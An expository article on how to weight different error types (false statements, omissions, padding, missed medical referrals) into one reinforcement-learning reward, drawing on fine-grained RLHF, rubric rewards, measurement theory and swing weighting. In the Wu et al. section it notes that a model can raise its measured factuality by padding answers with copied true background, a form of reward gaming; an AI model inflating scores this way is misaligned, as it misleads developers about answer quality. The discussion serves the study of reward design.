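# How to weight different kinds of model errors when combining them into one training signal

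## Error types, rewards and the weighted sum

A language model's answer may contain a false statement, leave out something the reader needed, give unsafe advice, or be correct but padded. To reduce these faults, developers often use reinforcement learning, a training method in which a program scores the model's answers and adjusts the model toward the ones with higher scores. The method usually requires one number per answer, so developers have to combine the scores for different faults. How they combine them determines how many padded answers count the same as one false statement. Most systems set these tradeoffs with a list of weights.

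### How a reward trains a model

In reinforcement learning, the language model is called a *policy*. Given a prompt and the text so far, it produces the next token (a word or part of a word). A *reward function* assigns a number, the reward, to the output. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes training as a loop. The current model generates answers, the reward function scores them, an optimization algorithm changes the model's parameters to raise the expected reward, and the changed model generates the next batch. The scores can come from human preferences, from another model that acts as a judge, or from something a computer can check, such as whether code passes its tests.

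A reward of 0.6 may be excellent for a hard question and poor for an easy one, so the algorithm needs a baseline. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older of two common algorithms, trains a second model, often of similar size, to predict the reward. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, doesn't need the second model. It samples a group of answers to the same question (64 in that work) and scores each one, then subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation to get the answer's *advantage*. Training makes an answer's tokens more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, so a mediocre answer can become more likely if the others in its group are worse. A separate penalty limits how far the model can drift from a reference version of itself.

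### Weights as exchange rates

An *error type* is one kind of fault, scored separately from the others. Let eₖ be the number of errors of type k in an answer and wₖ the penalty for one such error, its *per-error weight*. The simplest combined reward is the weighted sum:

R = −Σ wₖeₖ

*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) describes the general form, called linear scalarization, which multiplies the value on each objective by its weight and adds the products.

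When errors are combined in one sum, fewer errors of one type can offset more of another. An extra error of type 1 lowers R by w₁, and removing w₁/w₂ errors of type 2 restores R. That ratio is the *exchange rate* between the two types. If a false statement has a weight of 5 and a padded passage a weight of 1, one false statement lowers R as much as five padded passages. Doubling both weights doubles every reward without changing the order of the answers, so only the ratio affects their ranking.

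The exchange rate can determine whether training encourages or discourages an answer. Suppose a model gives four answers to one question, with the error counts below. Each answer's advantage here is its reward minus the group average; dividing by the standard deviation would change the advantage's size but not its sign.

| Answer | False statements | Padded passages | Advantage at weights 5 and 1 | Advantage at weights 2 and 1 |
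|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 | +0.25 | −1.25 |
| B | 1 | 0 | −0.75 | +0.75 |
| C | 1 | 2 | −2.75 | −1.25 |
| D | 0 | 1 | +3.25 | +1.75 |

Both columns use the same answers and errors, with different weights. Answer D does well and answer C does badly in both. At a ratio of five to one, training pushes toward the long-winded, accurate answer A and away from the brief, false answer B. At two to one, it pushes toward B and away from A.

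### An experiment with three error scores

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) tried this on a real model in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, changing one weight and measuring the result. They started from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare whole answers and a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer. A single overall preference doesn't show which fault led to it. Their alternative, Fine-Grained RLHF, therefore uses a separate reward model for each error type.

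The task was to answer ambiguous factual questions from Wikipedia passages supplied with each question. The researchers first trained T5-large, a small model by present standards, on 1,000 human-written answers. Annotators then marked the faults in its answers to further questions: irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text; statements that were incorrect or unsupported by the passages; and missing information. The annotators rarely agreed on exactly where a fault began and ended, but they agreed reasonably well on whether a sub-sentence (a piece of a sentence between commas or semicolons) was irrelevant and whether a sentence was false. The researchers therefore scored relevance by sub-sentence and factual accuracy by sentence.

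The relevance model scores each sub-sentence +1 if it finds no error and −1 if it finds one. The factuality model does the same for each sentence. The completeness model, trained on pairs of answers in which one left out less than the other, gives the whole answer a single score. During PPO training, the researchers multiplied these scores by weights of 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness, and added each product to the reward at the end of the segment it belonged to.

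With those weights, a sentence that goes from true to false moves its score from +1 to −1, which lowers the weighted sum by 1.0. A sub-sentence that becomes irrelevant lowers it by 0.6. One false sentence therefore counts the same as about 1.7 irrelevant sub-sentences. Omissions have no comparable figure because the completeness score comes from comparisons and is not a count.

With the standard weights, annotators who compared overall quality preferred the fine-grained model to ordinary RLHF in 30.5% of cases and ranked it lower in 24.5%, with ties in the rest. That is a modest lead, though the rival had trained directly on such preferences. The more interesting result for the question of weights came when Wu and colleagues held factuality at 0.5 and completeness at 0.3 and varied only the weight on relevance:

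| Relevance weight | Irrelevant sub-sentences per false sentence | Relevance score | Factuality score | Completeness score | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.25 | 0.637 | 0.760 | −0.231 | 74.92 |
| 0.3 | 1.67 | 0.513 | 0.816 | 0.139 | 98.66 |
| 0.2 | 2.50 | 0.425 | 0.860 | 0.241 | 109.63 |

The relevance score is the share of sub-sentences in which the relevance model found no error, and the factuality score is the share of sentences in which the factuality model found none. Lowering the relevance weight from 0.4 to 0.2 raised factuality from 0.760 to 0.860, cut relevance from 0.637 to 0.425, and made answers almost half as long again. Factuality rose although its own weight had not changed, because that weight was now larger relative to the relevance weight.

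Wu and colleagues attribute the pattern to how the model used the passages. A strong penalty on irrelevance favours a short, direct reply, while a weak one lets the model copy supporting material from the source, which is usually true. This is a reason for some caution about the factuality gain. More than 80% of the factual errors that annotators marked were in direct answers, so a model can raise its share of true sentences by adding accurate background to the same doubtful answer. The scores also came from the reward models used in training, and the relevance model matched human labels only about 70% of the time. However, the researchers read 30 examples themselves, and 24 fitted the pattern.

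The trend also does not continue down to a weight of zero. In a separate test on development questions, the researchers removed the relevance model. Average length rose from about 102 to 179 as the model copied large parts of the passages, and factuality fell from 0.825 to 0.771. Removing the factuality model produced short, confident replies. One gave the cost of raising the wrecked cruise ship *Costa Concordia* as about $2 billion, but in the passage that figure covered the whole disaster, including compensation and scrapping. Someone who changes a weight can guess which way the corresponding score will move, but may have to train the model to find out how the other scores change.

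Wu and colleagues chose the standard weights by search. They fixed factuality at 0.5, tried values between 0 and 0.5 for the other two, and kept a combination that let all three rewards rise during training. This is a sensible way to get a stable training run. However, the weights also imply a figure for how much worse a false sentence is for a reader than an irrelevant clause, and the search did not involve estimating this.

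### From reward models to rubrics

Developers can get separate scores without training a reward model for every fault by writing a *rubric*, a list of criteria for judging an answer, and having a language model check each one. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to educational measurement. The finest-grained rubrics break quality into yes-or-no items. In HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark for medical conversations, each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, according to *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025). The scoring program adds up the points for every criterion an answer meets, divides by the highest total available and limits the result to between 0 and 1. A harmful suggestion worth −10 cancels two helpful statements worth +5 each.

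Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used such lists for training. For each question in medicine or science, a language model wrote 7 to 20 criteria from a reference answer and labelled each one Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall. The researchers set the weights by hand at 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9, respectively. A judge model checked every criterion, and the reward was the weight of the satisfied criteria divided by the total weight. GRPO then compared 16 answers per question. An essential point counts for a little more than three optional ones. Falling into a pitfall, such as giving misinformation, lowers the reward slightly less than missing one essential point, and not every doctor would agree with that ranking.

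Gunjal and colleagues also gave the judge the whole rubric and asked for a single rating from 1 to 10. This version had the best results overall, and they concede that explicit weights, though easier to interpret, are hard to tune and can be brittle. But to give a single rating, the judge still has to weigh one fault against another, so it uses *implicit weights* that nobody chose or can look up.

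Rubric rewards are now a common form of the method. In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) define the reward as the same sum of weights times criterion scores. *RAR²* (2026), from Tencent's Hunyuan team and several universities, starts from a normalized version of that sum for work in medicine, law and finance.

### A medical assistant with three faults

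Medicine shows why the weights matter, because some medical errors do much more harm than others. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health tool on cases written by clinicians. In 33 of 64 responses to clear emergencies, the tool advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department. The researchers note that advice that is too relaxed can delay life-saving treatment, while advice that is too cautious mainly increases the use of health services.

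The 52% figure is shaky. The 64 responses covered only two conditions, and 28 of the 33 failures concerned asthma. A reply, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), used the study's prompts with six models and found a failure rate of 17%. All of those failures were in one version of the asthma case, where the emergency label is open to dispute. It is therefore uncertain how often such tools miss an emergency, but developers still have reason to score this error.

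In every 100 answers, a hypothetical AI medical assistant misses 2 emergency referrals, makes 10 false statements and pads 60 of the answers with needless text. Further training could reduce these counts to 0, 4 and 10.

If all three errors have a weight of 1, the total reward for 100 answers starts at −72 and could rise to −14 with every count falling. But with the same weights, a model with 42 missed referrals, 10 false statements and 10 padded replies would also count as an improvement, with a total of −62. The reduction in padding outweighs 40 more patients whom the assistant failed to send to hospital. With a weight of 10 on missed referrals, that model would score worse than the original, but 50 fewer padded replies would still outweigh four more missed referrals. Any finite weight allows some trade of this kind, which is one reason some developers use methods other than adding.

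Anyone who does add the errors together needs a basis for the weights, and there are three main candidates. The first is frequency, or how often each error occurs. In this example, weighting by frequency would emphasize padding. The second is severity, or how much harm one occurrence does, which would emphasize the missed referral. The third is stakeholder judgment, meaning the tradeoffs that patients, clinicians or the developer say they would accept, or that their past choices imply.

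## When error scores can meaningfully be added

Suppose annotators label each error minor, major or critical, and a developer codes the labels as 1, 2 and 3 to compute a reward. Answer A has one critical error and answer B has four minor ones. Adding the codes gives A a penalty of 3 and B a penalty of 4, so A ranks higher. A colleague who thinks critical errors deserve more emphasis then changes the codes to 1, 5 and 25. A's penalty is now 25 and B's is still 4, so B ranks higher. Both codings preserve the annotators' order, which is the only information the annotators gave, so the labels don't justify choosing one ranking over the other.

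Rubrics can have the same problem. Gunjal and colleagues gave essential, important and optional criteria weights of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3, so missing two important criteria carries a larger penalty than missing one essential criterion (1.4 against 1.0). With weights of 1.0, 0.4 and 0.3, which fit the labels just as well, missing two important criteria carries the smaller penalty (0.8 against 1.0).

### Scale types and meaningfulness

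Representational measurement theory explains when arithmetic on numbers is informative about the things they stand for. It starts from relations between those things that hold before anyone assigns numbers. Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr (2022), in *Response to Moffat's Comment on "Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation"*, use the standard example of rods. Anyone can lay two rods side by side to see which is longer, or join them end to end. A scale of length gives the longer rod the larger number, and gives two joined rods the sum of their numbers. Adding lengths makes sense because it corresponds to joining rods. Metres and feet both work this way, and every other scale that does is a multiple of metres. Squaring the numbers would keep the rods in order, but the number for two joined rods would no longer be the sum of the numbers for each.

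A change of numbers that preserves everything a scale represents is an *admissible transformation*. In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens used these transformations to classify scales:

| Scale | What the numbers represent | Admissible transformations | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Order | Any strictly increasing function | Minor, major, critical |
| Interval | Order and relative size of differences | x → rx + s, with r > 0 | Temperature in Celsius |
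| Ratio | All of the above, and ratios | x → rx, with r > 0 | Words of padding |

People can easily infer too much from numbers on an ordinal scale. In *Batch Evaluation Metrics in Information Retrieval*, Moffat (2022) gives the example of a hospital patient who rates their pain at eight one day and four the next. The pain has decreased, but we can't conclude that it has halved.

A statement about measurements is *meaningful* if every admissible transformation, such as converting metres to feet, leaves its truth or falsity unchanged. *Meaningful, Useful and Legitimate Information in the Use of Index Numbers* (2025) points out that this is different from being true. "A Chihuahua is three times as tall as a Great Dane" is meaningful because it is false in both metres and feet. "Answer A has a lower total penalty than answer B" is not meaningful, since it is true under one coding of the severity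 labels and false under the other.

Whether a statement is meaningful depends on the calculation as well as the scale. Ferrante and colleagues compare five temperatures from Paris with five from Rome. Paris has the lower mean in both Celsius (10.4 against 11.2) and Fahrenheit (50.72 against 52.16), and would on any other interval scale of temperature. But its geometric mean, the fifth root of the product of the five values, is higher than Rome's in Celsius (5.40 against 5.27) and lower in Fahrenheit (46.74 against 48.17).

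Severity scores on an interval scale cannot be meaningfully added when answers contain different numbers of errors, because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. Suppose errors are coded 1, 2 or 3 by severity, and answer A has one error coded 3 while answer B has four coded 1. B has the larger total penalty, 4 against 3. Subtracting 0.9 from every code preserves the differences between codes, but it lowers A's total by 0.9 and B's by 3.6, so A now has the larger penalty, 2.1 against 0.4. Adding severity scores therefore requires a ratio scale, on which zero means no harm.

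The choice of zero also matters in the experiment by Wu and colleagues. Scoring true sentences +1 and false ones −1, with a weight of 0.5, gives the model an incentive to write more, because each additional true sentence adds 0.5 to the reward. Scores of 0 and −2 would keep the same gap between true and false sentences, but additional true sentences would add nothing.

### Which combinations each scale allows

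Mathematicians have worked out which formulas remain meaningful for each type of scale. For scores on a shared ordinal scale, *Meaningful aggregation functions mapping ordinal scales into an ordinal scale* (Marichal and Mesiar, 2009) rules out the arithmetic mean and allows the median. More generally, *Aggregation functions for decision making* (Marichal, 2009) reports that a formula must be an order statistic if it treats all the scores alike and its result stays on the same ordinal scale and never falls when a score rises. An order statistic is a score chosen by its position in the sorted list, such as the lowest, the median or the highest.

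A developer could therefore compare answers by their worst error. Answer B would rank above answer A under every coding, because B's worst error is minor and A's is critical. However, this rule ignores the number of errors, so an answer with a hundred minor errors would also rank above A.

Interval scores allow weighted sums over a fixed list of criteria, provided that the weights change with the units. If someone replaces a score x with rx + s, its weight w has to become w/r. The total for every answer then shifts by the same constant, so the ranking doesn't change. Suppose a programmer recodes the factuality scores of Wu and colleagues as 0 or 1 and leaves the weight at 0.5. A false sentence now lowers the total by 0.5 instead of 1.0, which is less than the 0.6 for an irrelevant sub-sentence. To keep the original ratio between the two penalties, the programmer has to double the factuality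 weight.

If all the criteria share one interval scale, a weighted mean has few alternatives. Marichal adds a consistency requirement called bisymmetry. In a table with a row for each judge and a column for each criterion, combining the scores within each row and then combining the results must give the same answer as starting with the columns. Only three kinds of formula meet this requirement while giving a result that stays on the same interval scale and never falls when a score rises: weighted means, the minimum of some set of scores, and the maximum of some set.

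With ratio scales whose units are independent of one another, a sum with fixed coefficients fails. Let two answers have quality scores of (1, 6) and (3, 3). Their sums are 7 and 6. Halving the unit of the first score doubles its numbers, and the sums become 8 and 9. The products are 6 and 9 before the change and 12 and 18 after it, so their order is safe. Marichal and Mesiar give the general result. If the output is also on a ratio scale and the formula is continuous, it must be a product of powers:

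F = a · x₁^c₁ · x₂^c₂ · … · xₙ^cₙ

Changing a unit multiplies every answer's F by the same factor. Products are awkward for error counts, though, because a single zero count makes the product zero, whatever the other counts are.

Under this result, ratio-scale scores can still be combined in a weighted sum, because the result applies only to formulas whose coefficients stay fixed when the units change. A weight has a unit, such as points per false statement or points per padded word, so its value changes when the score's unit changes. For example, a weight of 1 point per 40-word padded passage becomes 0.025 points per padded word, and the total stays the same.

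### When judgments fit a sum

Correct units don't guarantee that a sum describes how bad an answer is. The economist Gérard Debreu in 1960, and R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey in 1964, started with a person's ranking of whole options. They worked out when each level of each criterion can be assigned a number so that the totals reproduce the ranking. Luce and Tukey's approach is known as additive conjoint measurement.

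The main condition is *preferential independence*, which means that when two answers have the same levels on some criteria, their ranking doesn't depend on what those levels are. If this holds for every group of criteria and at least three criteria matter, then the ranking can be represented by a sum of separate scores, one for each criterion, given some technical assumptions such as continuity.

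Medical errors can easily violate the condition. Suppose a doctor judges a false dosage to be as bad as 5 padded passages if the answer also refers the patient to a hospital, where someone will probably catch the mistake, but as bad as 50 if it doesn't. One answer has a false dosage and no padding, and another has the right dosage and 20 padded passages. The doctor prefers the first answer if both include the referral, but the second if both omit it. In a weighted sum, omitting the referral adds the same penalty to both answers, so no set of weights can reproduce both preferences.

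The developer can fix the sum by adding "false dosage without a referral" as an error type with its own weight. Marichal describes a more general method, the Choquet integral, which assigns weights to combinations of criteria as well as to single ones. Both methods require many more judgments, since even ten error types form 45 pairs.

With only two criteria, preferential independence requires little more than that an additional error always makes an answer worse. Luce and Tukey therefore used a stronger condition, *double cancellation*. Let a, b and c be levels of one criterion and x, y and z levels of the other, and read ≽ as "at least as bad as":

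If (a, y) ≽ (b, x) and (b, z) ≽ (c, y), then (a, z) ≽ (c, x).

Suppose a doctor considers one omission at least as bad as one false statement, and one false statement with two omissions at least as bad as two false statements with one omission. Write o₁ and o₂ for the penalties for one and two omissions, and f₁ and f₂ for the penalties for one and two false statements. If penalties add, these judgments mean that o₁ ≥ f₁ and f₁ + o₂ ≥ f₂ + o₁. Adding the inequalities and cancelling common terms gives o₂ ≥ f₂, so two omissions must be at least as bad as two false statements. If the doctor disagrees, perhaps because two false statements in an otherwise complete answer are especially convincing, no additive penalty fits all three judgments.

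If double cancellation and the technical conditions hold, Luce and Tukey's theorem gives each criterion an interval scale, and the scales share a unit. These scales come entirely from comparisons of combinations, which the annotators who labelled errors minor, major or critical never made. Their labels therefore could not determine whether one critical error outweighs four minor ones.

The weighted sum of error counts also requires every further error of a type to add the same penalty. An additive representation doesn't require this in general, so it can give the first false statement a penalty of 10 and the second a penalty of 2.

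### Combining different types of scale

Developers often want to combine scores that are on different types of scale. The number of padding words is on a ratio scale, while a severity label is on an ordinal one. A completeness score learned from pairs of answers has no natural zero. *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types* (Hedden and Nebel, 2024) discusses this problem for concepts in general. For instance, a person's welfare might depend on pleasure (measured on a ratio scale), preference satisfaction (interval) and the contemplation of beauty (ordinal). Treating all three as ordinal discards information, and turning the ordinal ranks into numbers requires an arbitrary choice.

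A theorem by Anna Khmelnitskaya seems to show that no sensible combination is possible when the criteria fall into groups that cannot be compared with one another. The theorem covers complete rankings that depend only on the scores and meet three conditions. An option that does better on every criterion must rank higher, very small changes in the scores must not overturn a strict ranking, and the ranking must stay the same when each group's scores undergo any transformation admissible for that group. Khmelnitskaya proved that one group then determines the whole ranking, and the other groups cannot even break ties.

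Suppose answers are scored on accuracy and brevity, and an answer with scores of (1, −1) ranks above one with scores of (0, 0). Multiplying the brevity scores by 1,000 is admissible on all three types of scale, so an answer with scores of (1, −1,000) must also rank above (0, 0). By the same reasoning, any gain in accuracy outweighs any loss of brevity. Combining scores as a product of powers avoids this result only when every score is positive and on a ratio scale.

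Hedden and Nebel consider several ways to avoid the problem. A developer could let small changes overturn a ranking, which would permit strict priorities such as accuracy first and brevity only as a tiebreaker. Hedden and Nebel find such priorities too extreme for most concepts. The developer could also leave some answers unranked, but they are sympathetic to the view that comparisons should be complete. They also don't want to compare criteria directly, because it seems nonsensical to them to compare how much someone knows with how much pleasure that person feels.

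Hedden and Nebel's own solution is to reject the requirement about transformations. If all the brevity scores double, someone may have halved the unit, or the answers may really have become twice as brief. A change of unit should not affect the ranking, but a real change in the answers might. Plain numbers are the same in both cases, so Hedden and Nebel replace them with quantities such as 5 kilograms. They then show that one can add scores by choosing a reference amount for each ratio scale, a reference difference for each interval scale and a particular set of numbers for each ordinal scale, and summing the results. They offer this only as an illustration and do not claim that it gives a good ranking.

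I find no gap in this reply as an answer to the theorem, but it gives a developer little help with the weights.

A developer who codes a critical error as 25 is making a claim about harm, and still needs evidence that 25 is closer to the truth than 3.

The philosopher Michael Morreau has suggested that the weight of a criterion might vary with the subject, so that simplicity counts for more in one science than in another. Hedden and Nebel reply that such variation is a sign that the list of criteria does not yet include the fundamental ones. By this reasoning, a developer who wants to penalize false statements about medicine more than those about films should consider scoring the likely harm directly.

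### The dispute over search-engine scores

Researchers in information retrieval, the study of search engines, disagree about whether they must follow these rules in everyday practice. To compare search engines, they score each page of results and average the scores over many queries. A common score is reciprocal rank, which is 1/d if the first relevant document is in position d, and 0 if no document is relevant. In 2017 Norbert Fuhr objected that this score falls as much between first and second place as between second place and finding nothing. He concluded that reciprocal rank is only ordinal and that researchers should not compute it.

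In *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation*, Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr (2021) extended the objection to most of the popular measures. They proposed replacing each score with its position in the list of all possible scores, which makes the values equally spaced. For pages with three results, the reciprocal ranks 0, 1/3, 1/2 and 1 become 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. On average, this changed 25% of the decisions about which systems differed significantly. The choice of scale therefore affects the conclusions, but the 25% figure doesn't show which scale is right.

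Moffat replied that researchers may average any scores whose values have a justification outside the formula. For example, a university might have four ranks of professor, who earn $700, $750, $850 and $1,000 a week. The ranks are ordinal, so an "average professor" makes no sense, but the average salary does. In a later essay, *Categorical, Ratio, and Professorial Data* (2023), Moffat adds that a page with no relevant results has zero usefulness, which puts the scores on a ratio scale. Moffat also argues that spacing the scores equally distorts a measure, because it replaces one assumption about what users value with another.

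Ferrante and colleagues answer that equal spacing is one of the axioms for constructing an interval scale, and that a good reason for choosing some numbers doesn't make statements about them invariant. They accept that this rules out computing a mean of the professors' salaries. They want conclusions that generalize beyond one experiment, and they say their method keeps each measure's ordering of the results. According to Moffat, the chairs of a 2023 conference asked senior reviewers to check papers against guidelines that questioned the averaging of reciprocal ranks.

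Moffat has the better argument about salaries. Converting dollars to euros multiplies every average by the same factor, so comparisons of average salaries are invariant, however uneven the pay grades are. Reciprocal rank is harder to defend because usefulness has no established unit like the dollar. To justify the 1/d spacing, Moffat imagines a company that surveys its users and finds that they value results in those proportions. A real survey would support the spacing much better. Moffat also accepts that an average means little if the researcher was completely free to choose the numbers.

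Equal spacing would not settle which severity codes to use either. The method converts penalties of 0, 1, 5 and 25 to 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, which have the same proportions as 0, 1, 2 and 3, so answer A would again rank above answer B. By Moffat's standard, either coding is acceptable if the developer can defend it with evidence about harm. To rank these two answers, the developer only has to find out whether one critical error does more harm than four minor ones.

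## Swing weighting: setting weights from ranges of improvement

Developers often have to ask a subject expert how much harm an error does. The natural question is something like "How important is factuality compared with brevity?" Suppose a doctor answers that factuality is three times as important. The doctor may mean that one false statement is as bad as three padded passages, or that removing all the false statements from the model's output would be worth three times as much as removing all the padding. If the output contains six padded passages for every false statement, the second meaning makes one false statement as bad as 18 padded passages. The question doesn't specify which comparison to make, and the developer can't tell from the answer which one the doctor made.

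This problem is old in multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA), which compares options on several criteria. In MCDA, an *importance weight* is a rating of how much a criterion matters, without reference to any range. Parnell and Trainor (2009), in *Using the Swing Weight Matrix to Weight Multiple Objectives*, object that such a weight has no mathematical definition. Morton and Fasolo (2009), in *Behavioural decision theory for multi-criteria decision analysis*, regard direct questions about importance as meaningless and refuse to answer them.

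In a weighted sum, each weight has to be proportional to the value of a one-unit change in its score, as *A Comparison of Weighting Methods in Power Plant Siting* (1980) explains. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, give the example of a renter for whom a $20 cut in rent is worth as much as living 10 miles closer to work. An analyst scores both criteria from 0 to 100. If the rent cut gains 10 points and living 10 miles closer gains 50, rent needs five times the weight of distance for the two changes to count equally. If the distance scale covers only those 10 miles, living closer gains the full 100 points, and rent needs ten times the weight, even though the renter's preferences are the same.

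Analysts therefore ask how much people value an improvement across a stated range. A criterion's *swing weight* is the value of moving it from the worst to the best level in its range, relative to the value of doing the same for the other criteria.

### The steps, with the medical assistant

For the hypothetical medical assistant, the developer takes the current error counts per 100 answers as the worst levels and the counts that further training could reach as the best. This gives swings of 2 missed referrals, 6 false statements and 50 padded answers.

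A clinician then imagines an assistant at the worst level on all three criteria and chooses which criterion to move to its best level first. The clinician picks missed referrals, so eliminating the two missed referrals gets 100 points. The clinician next rates the move from 10 false statements to 4 at 60 points, meaning it is worth 60% as much as eliminating the missed referrals. The move from 60 padded answers to 10 gets 20 points.

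| Error type | Worst level | Best level | Swing | Rating of the swing | Normalized swing weight | Per-error weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed referral | 2 | 0 | 2 | 100 | 0.56 | 50 |
| False statement | 10 | 4 | 6 | 60 | 0.33 | 10 |
| Padded answer | 60 | 10 | 50 | 20 | 0.11 | 0.4 |

The normalized weights are the ratings divided by their total of 180. They belong with scores that run from 0 at the worst level to 1 at the best. A reward function usually counts errors instead, so the developer has to convert the weights. Let Sₖ be the rating for error type k, rₖ its swing and eₖ the number of errors. The value of a given level is then

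Sₖ × (worst level − eₖ) / rₖ = constant − (Sₖ / rₖ) × eₖ

The constant doesn't affect the ranking, so the per-error weight is the rating divided by the swing, which gives 50, 10 and 0.4. Dividing all three by 0.4 gives a ratio of 125:25:1, so one missed referral counts the same as 5 false statements or 125 padded answers.

Before using these numbers, the developer should test them against other judgments by the same clinician. The ratings imply that eliminating two missed referrals is worth more than the other two improvements together, since 100 is more than 60 + 20. A clinician who would rather have the other two has to revise either the ratings or that preference. The ratios should also be consistent. The referral swing is worth 5/3 of the false-statement swing, which is worth 3 times the padding swing, so a clinician comparing referrals directly with padding should judge the referral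 swing to be worth 5 times as much.

People often fail this last test. *Measuring value tradeoffs* (Baron, 2000) describes the same inconsistency in health judgments, for example when people compare blindness in one eye with total blindness, total blindness with death, and blindness in one eye with death. When Baron and colleagues asked people to make their answers consistent, the respondents raised no serious objections, and different methods of measuring the same values then agreed better. Asking the clinician to repair a contradiction is therefore a reasonable part of the method and need not force a preference on anyone.

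The clinician should also see the exchange rates. "Would you accept 125 more padded answers in every thousand to prevent one missed referral?" is more concrete than the question about ratings, and some clinicians will answer it differently. The figure of 125 is imprecise. It would have been 167 if the clinician had rated the padding swing at 15, and 100 if they had rated it at 25.

### The same ratings used as penalties

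Suppose instead that the developer asks the clinician only how important each kind of error is, without giving ranges. The clinician rates missed referrals, false statements and padding at 5, 3 and 1, and the developer subtracts the matching number from the reward for each error. The assistant starts with 100 penalty points for every 100 answers: 10 from missed referrals, 30 from false statements and 60 from padding. Training can gain 50 points by removing 50 padded answers, which is enough to offset ten additional missed referrals. With the swing weights, the same reduction in padding gains 20 points, and one additional missed referral loses 50.

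The ratings 5 : 3 : 1 are in the same proportions as 100 : 60 : 20. The clinician may have had the right swings in mind and given a good answer. The mistake was to apply a comparison of swings to single errors. Since the padding swing contains 25 times as many errors as the referral swing, the penalty for a missed referral ends up 25 times too small relative to the penalty for a padded answer.

*Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, UK government guidance updated in May 2024, tells officials not to derive weights from importance alone. For example, safety may matter greatly to a family choosing a car, but if all the cars have about the same safety score, it does little to distinguish them and should have a low weight. The guidance tells officials to set swing weights in a workshop with a trained facilitator, then vary the weights to see whether the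 ranking changes. In its worked example, option A beats option C by 85 to 78.5 when the second criterion has 50% of the weight. When that weight rises to 60% and the weights of two other criteria are reduced to compensate, C wins by 83 to 82.5.

The government allows this method only for narrowing a long list of options. Officials must use cost-benefit or cost-effectiveness analysis for the shortlist. A developer who puts swing weights into a reward function relies on them more heavily, because training optimizes the weighted total directly, with no second analysis unless the developer arranges one.

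### Whether people respond to the range

Swing weighting works only if people consider the stated range when giving their ratings. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt tested this with psychology students at the University of Southern California. In the first experiment, the students weighted six criteria for choosing an apartment and six for choosing a site for a liquefied natural gas plant. The instructions told them to consider the ranges and explained how. The researchers then widened or narrowed the range of one criterion in each problem, for example from 0–20 break-ins a year to 0–15, and asked for new weights.

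If a criterion's range shrinks by a quarter, its weight relative to the others should also shrink by a quarter. The researchers used each student's scores to calculate the correct new weight. Twenty students completed the task and gave 40 new weights, of which 19 moved in the right direction, 16 moved in the wrong one and 5 stayed the same. Only one of the 40 was correct. The required changes were small, typically 5% to 15% of the original weight, so random variation could account for part of the errors. The wrong weights changed the top-ranked option in only 3 of the 40 cases.

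The second experiment, with 69 students, made the change much harder to miss. An experimenter described three cars that differed in fuel economy and in how heavy they were, and gave fuel economy two thirds of the total weight. The students were then asked to imagine that each car's fuel economy had doubled, so that the range went from 10–30 miles per gallon to 20–60. If each extra mile per gallon is worth the same, the ratio of the weights should go from 2 : 1 to 4 : 1. In a group of 34 students, 24 left the weights unchanged and 5 gave exactly the right answer. The researchers told the other 35 that a change was necessary and asked for the new ratio. Only 7 moved it in the right direction.

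The result for the group of 35 is weaker evidence of error than it looks. Going from 10 to 30 miles per gallon saves 6.7 gallons every 100 miles, while going from 20 to 60 saves only 3.3, so someone who cares about the fuel bill would be right to lower the weight. The experimenter's scores gave each mile per gallon equal value, but some of the students may have been thinking about fuel costs. This doesn't help explain the 24 who wanted no change.

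In *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, Fischer (1995) later ran two experiments comparing three ways of asking people for weights. In one task, described by Baron, people weighted the salary and vacation days of a job. The salary range was $25,000 to $35,000, and the vacation range was either 10 to 20 days or 5 to 25. Doubling the vacation range should double its weight relative to salary. The wider range had no such effect when people rated importance directly, even though they could see the ranges. People adjusted more, but still not fully, when they compared the swings or used the trade-off method, in which a person changes one level until two swings are equally valuable.

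*The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) reports Fischer's results on an index of how fully people adjust their weights when a range changes, from 0 for no adjustment to 1 for complete adjustment. Direct ratings scored 0.12, swing weights 0.62 and trade-offs between 0.63 and 0.78. These results are strong evidence against asking about importance, but weaker evidence for trusting the first number a clinician gives for a swing, because people adjusted only partly with swing weights too.

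People can respond to ranges and still get the values wrong. Borcherding, Eppel and von Winterfeldt (1991), in *Comparison of Weighting Judgments in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, had 200 people weight criteria for choosing a nuclear waste site in the United States. They compared four methods: direct ratios, swing weights, trade-offs and "pricing out", which converts each criterion into money. The ratio and swing methods were quite consistent and agreed fairly well with each other, while trade-offs were the least consistent. Pricing out produced weights that differed most from those of the other methods but came closest to those of managers at the Department of Energy. The researchers concluded that the poor match with the managers cast doubt on the ratio and swing methods, and recommended careful, interactive trade-off questions together with pricing out.

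This counts against swing weights only to the extent that the managers were a good standard. They knew more about nuclear waste than the participants, but they may have cared about different things, in which case a method that measures values accurately should give the two groups different weights. For a medical assistant, the study is mainly a reason to ask the question in two ways and look into any disagreement.

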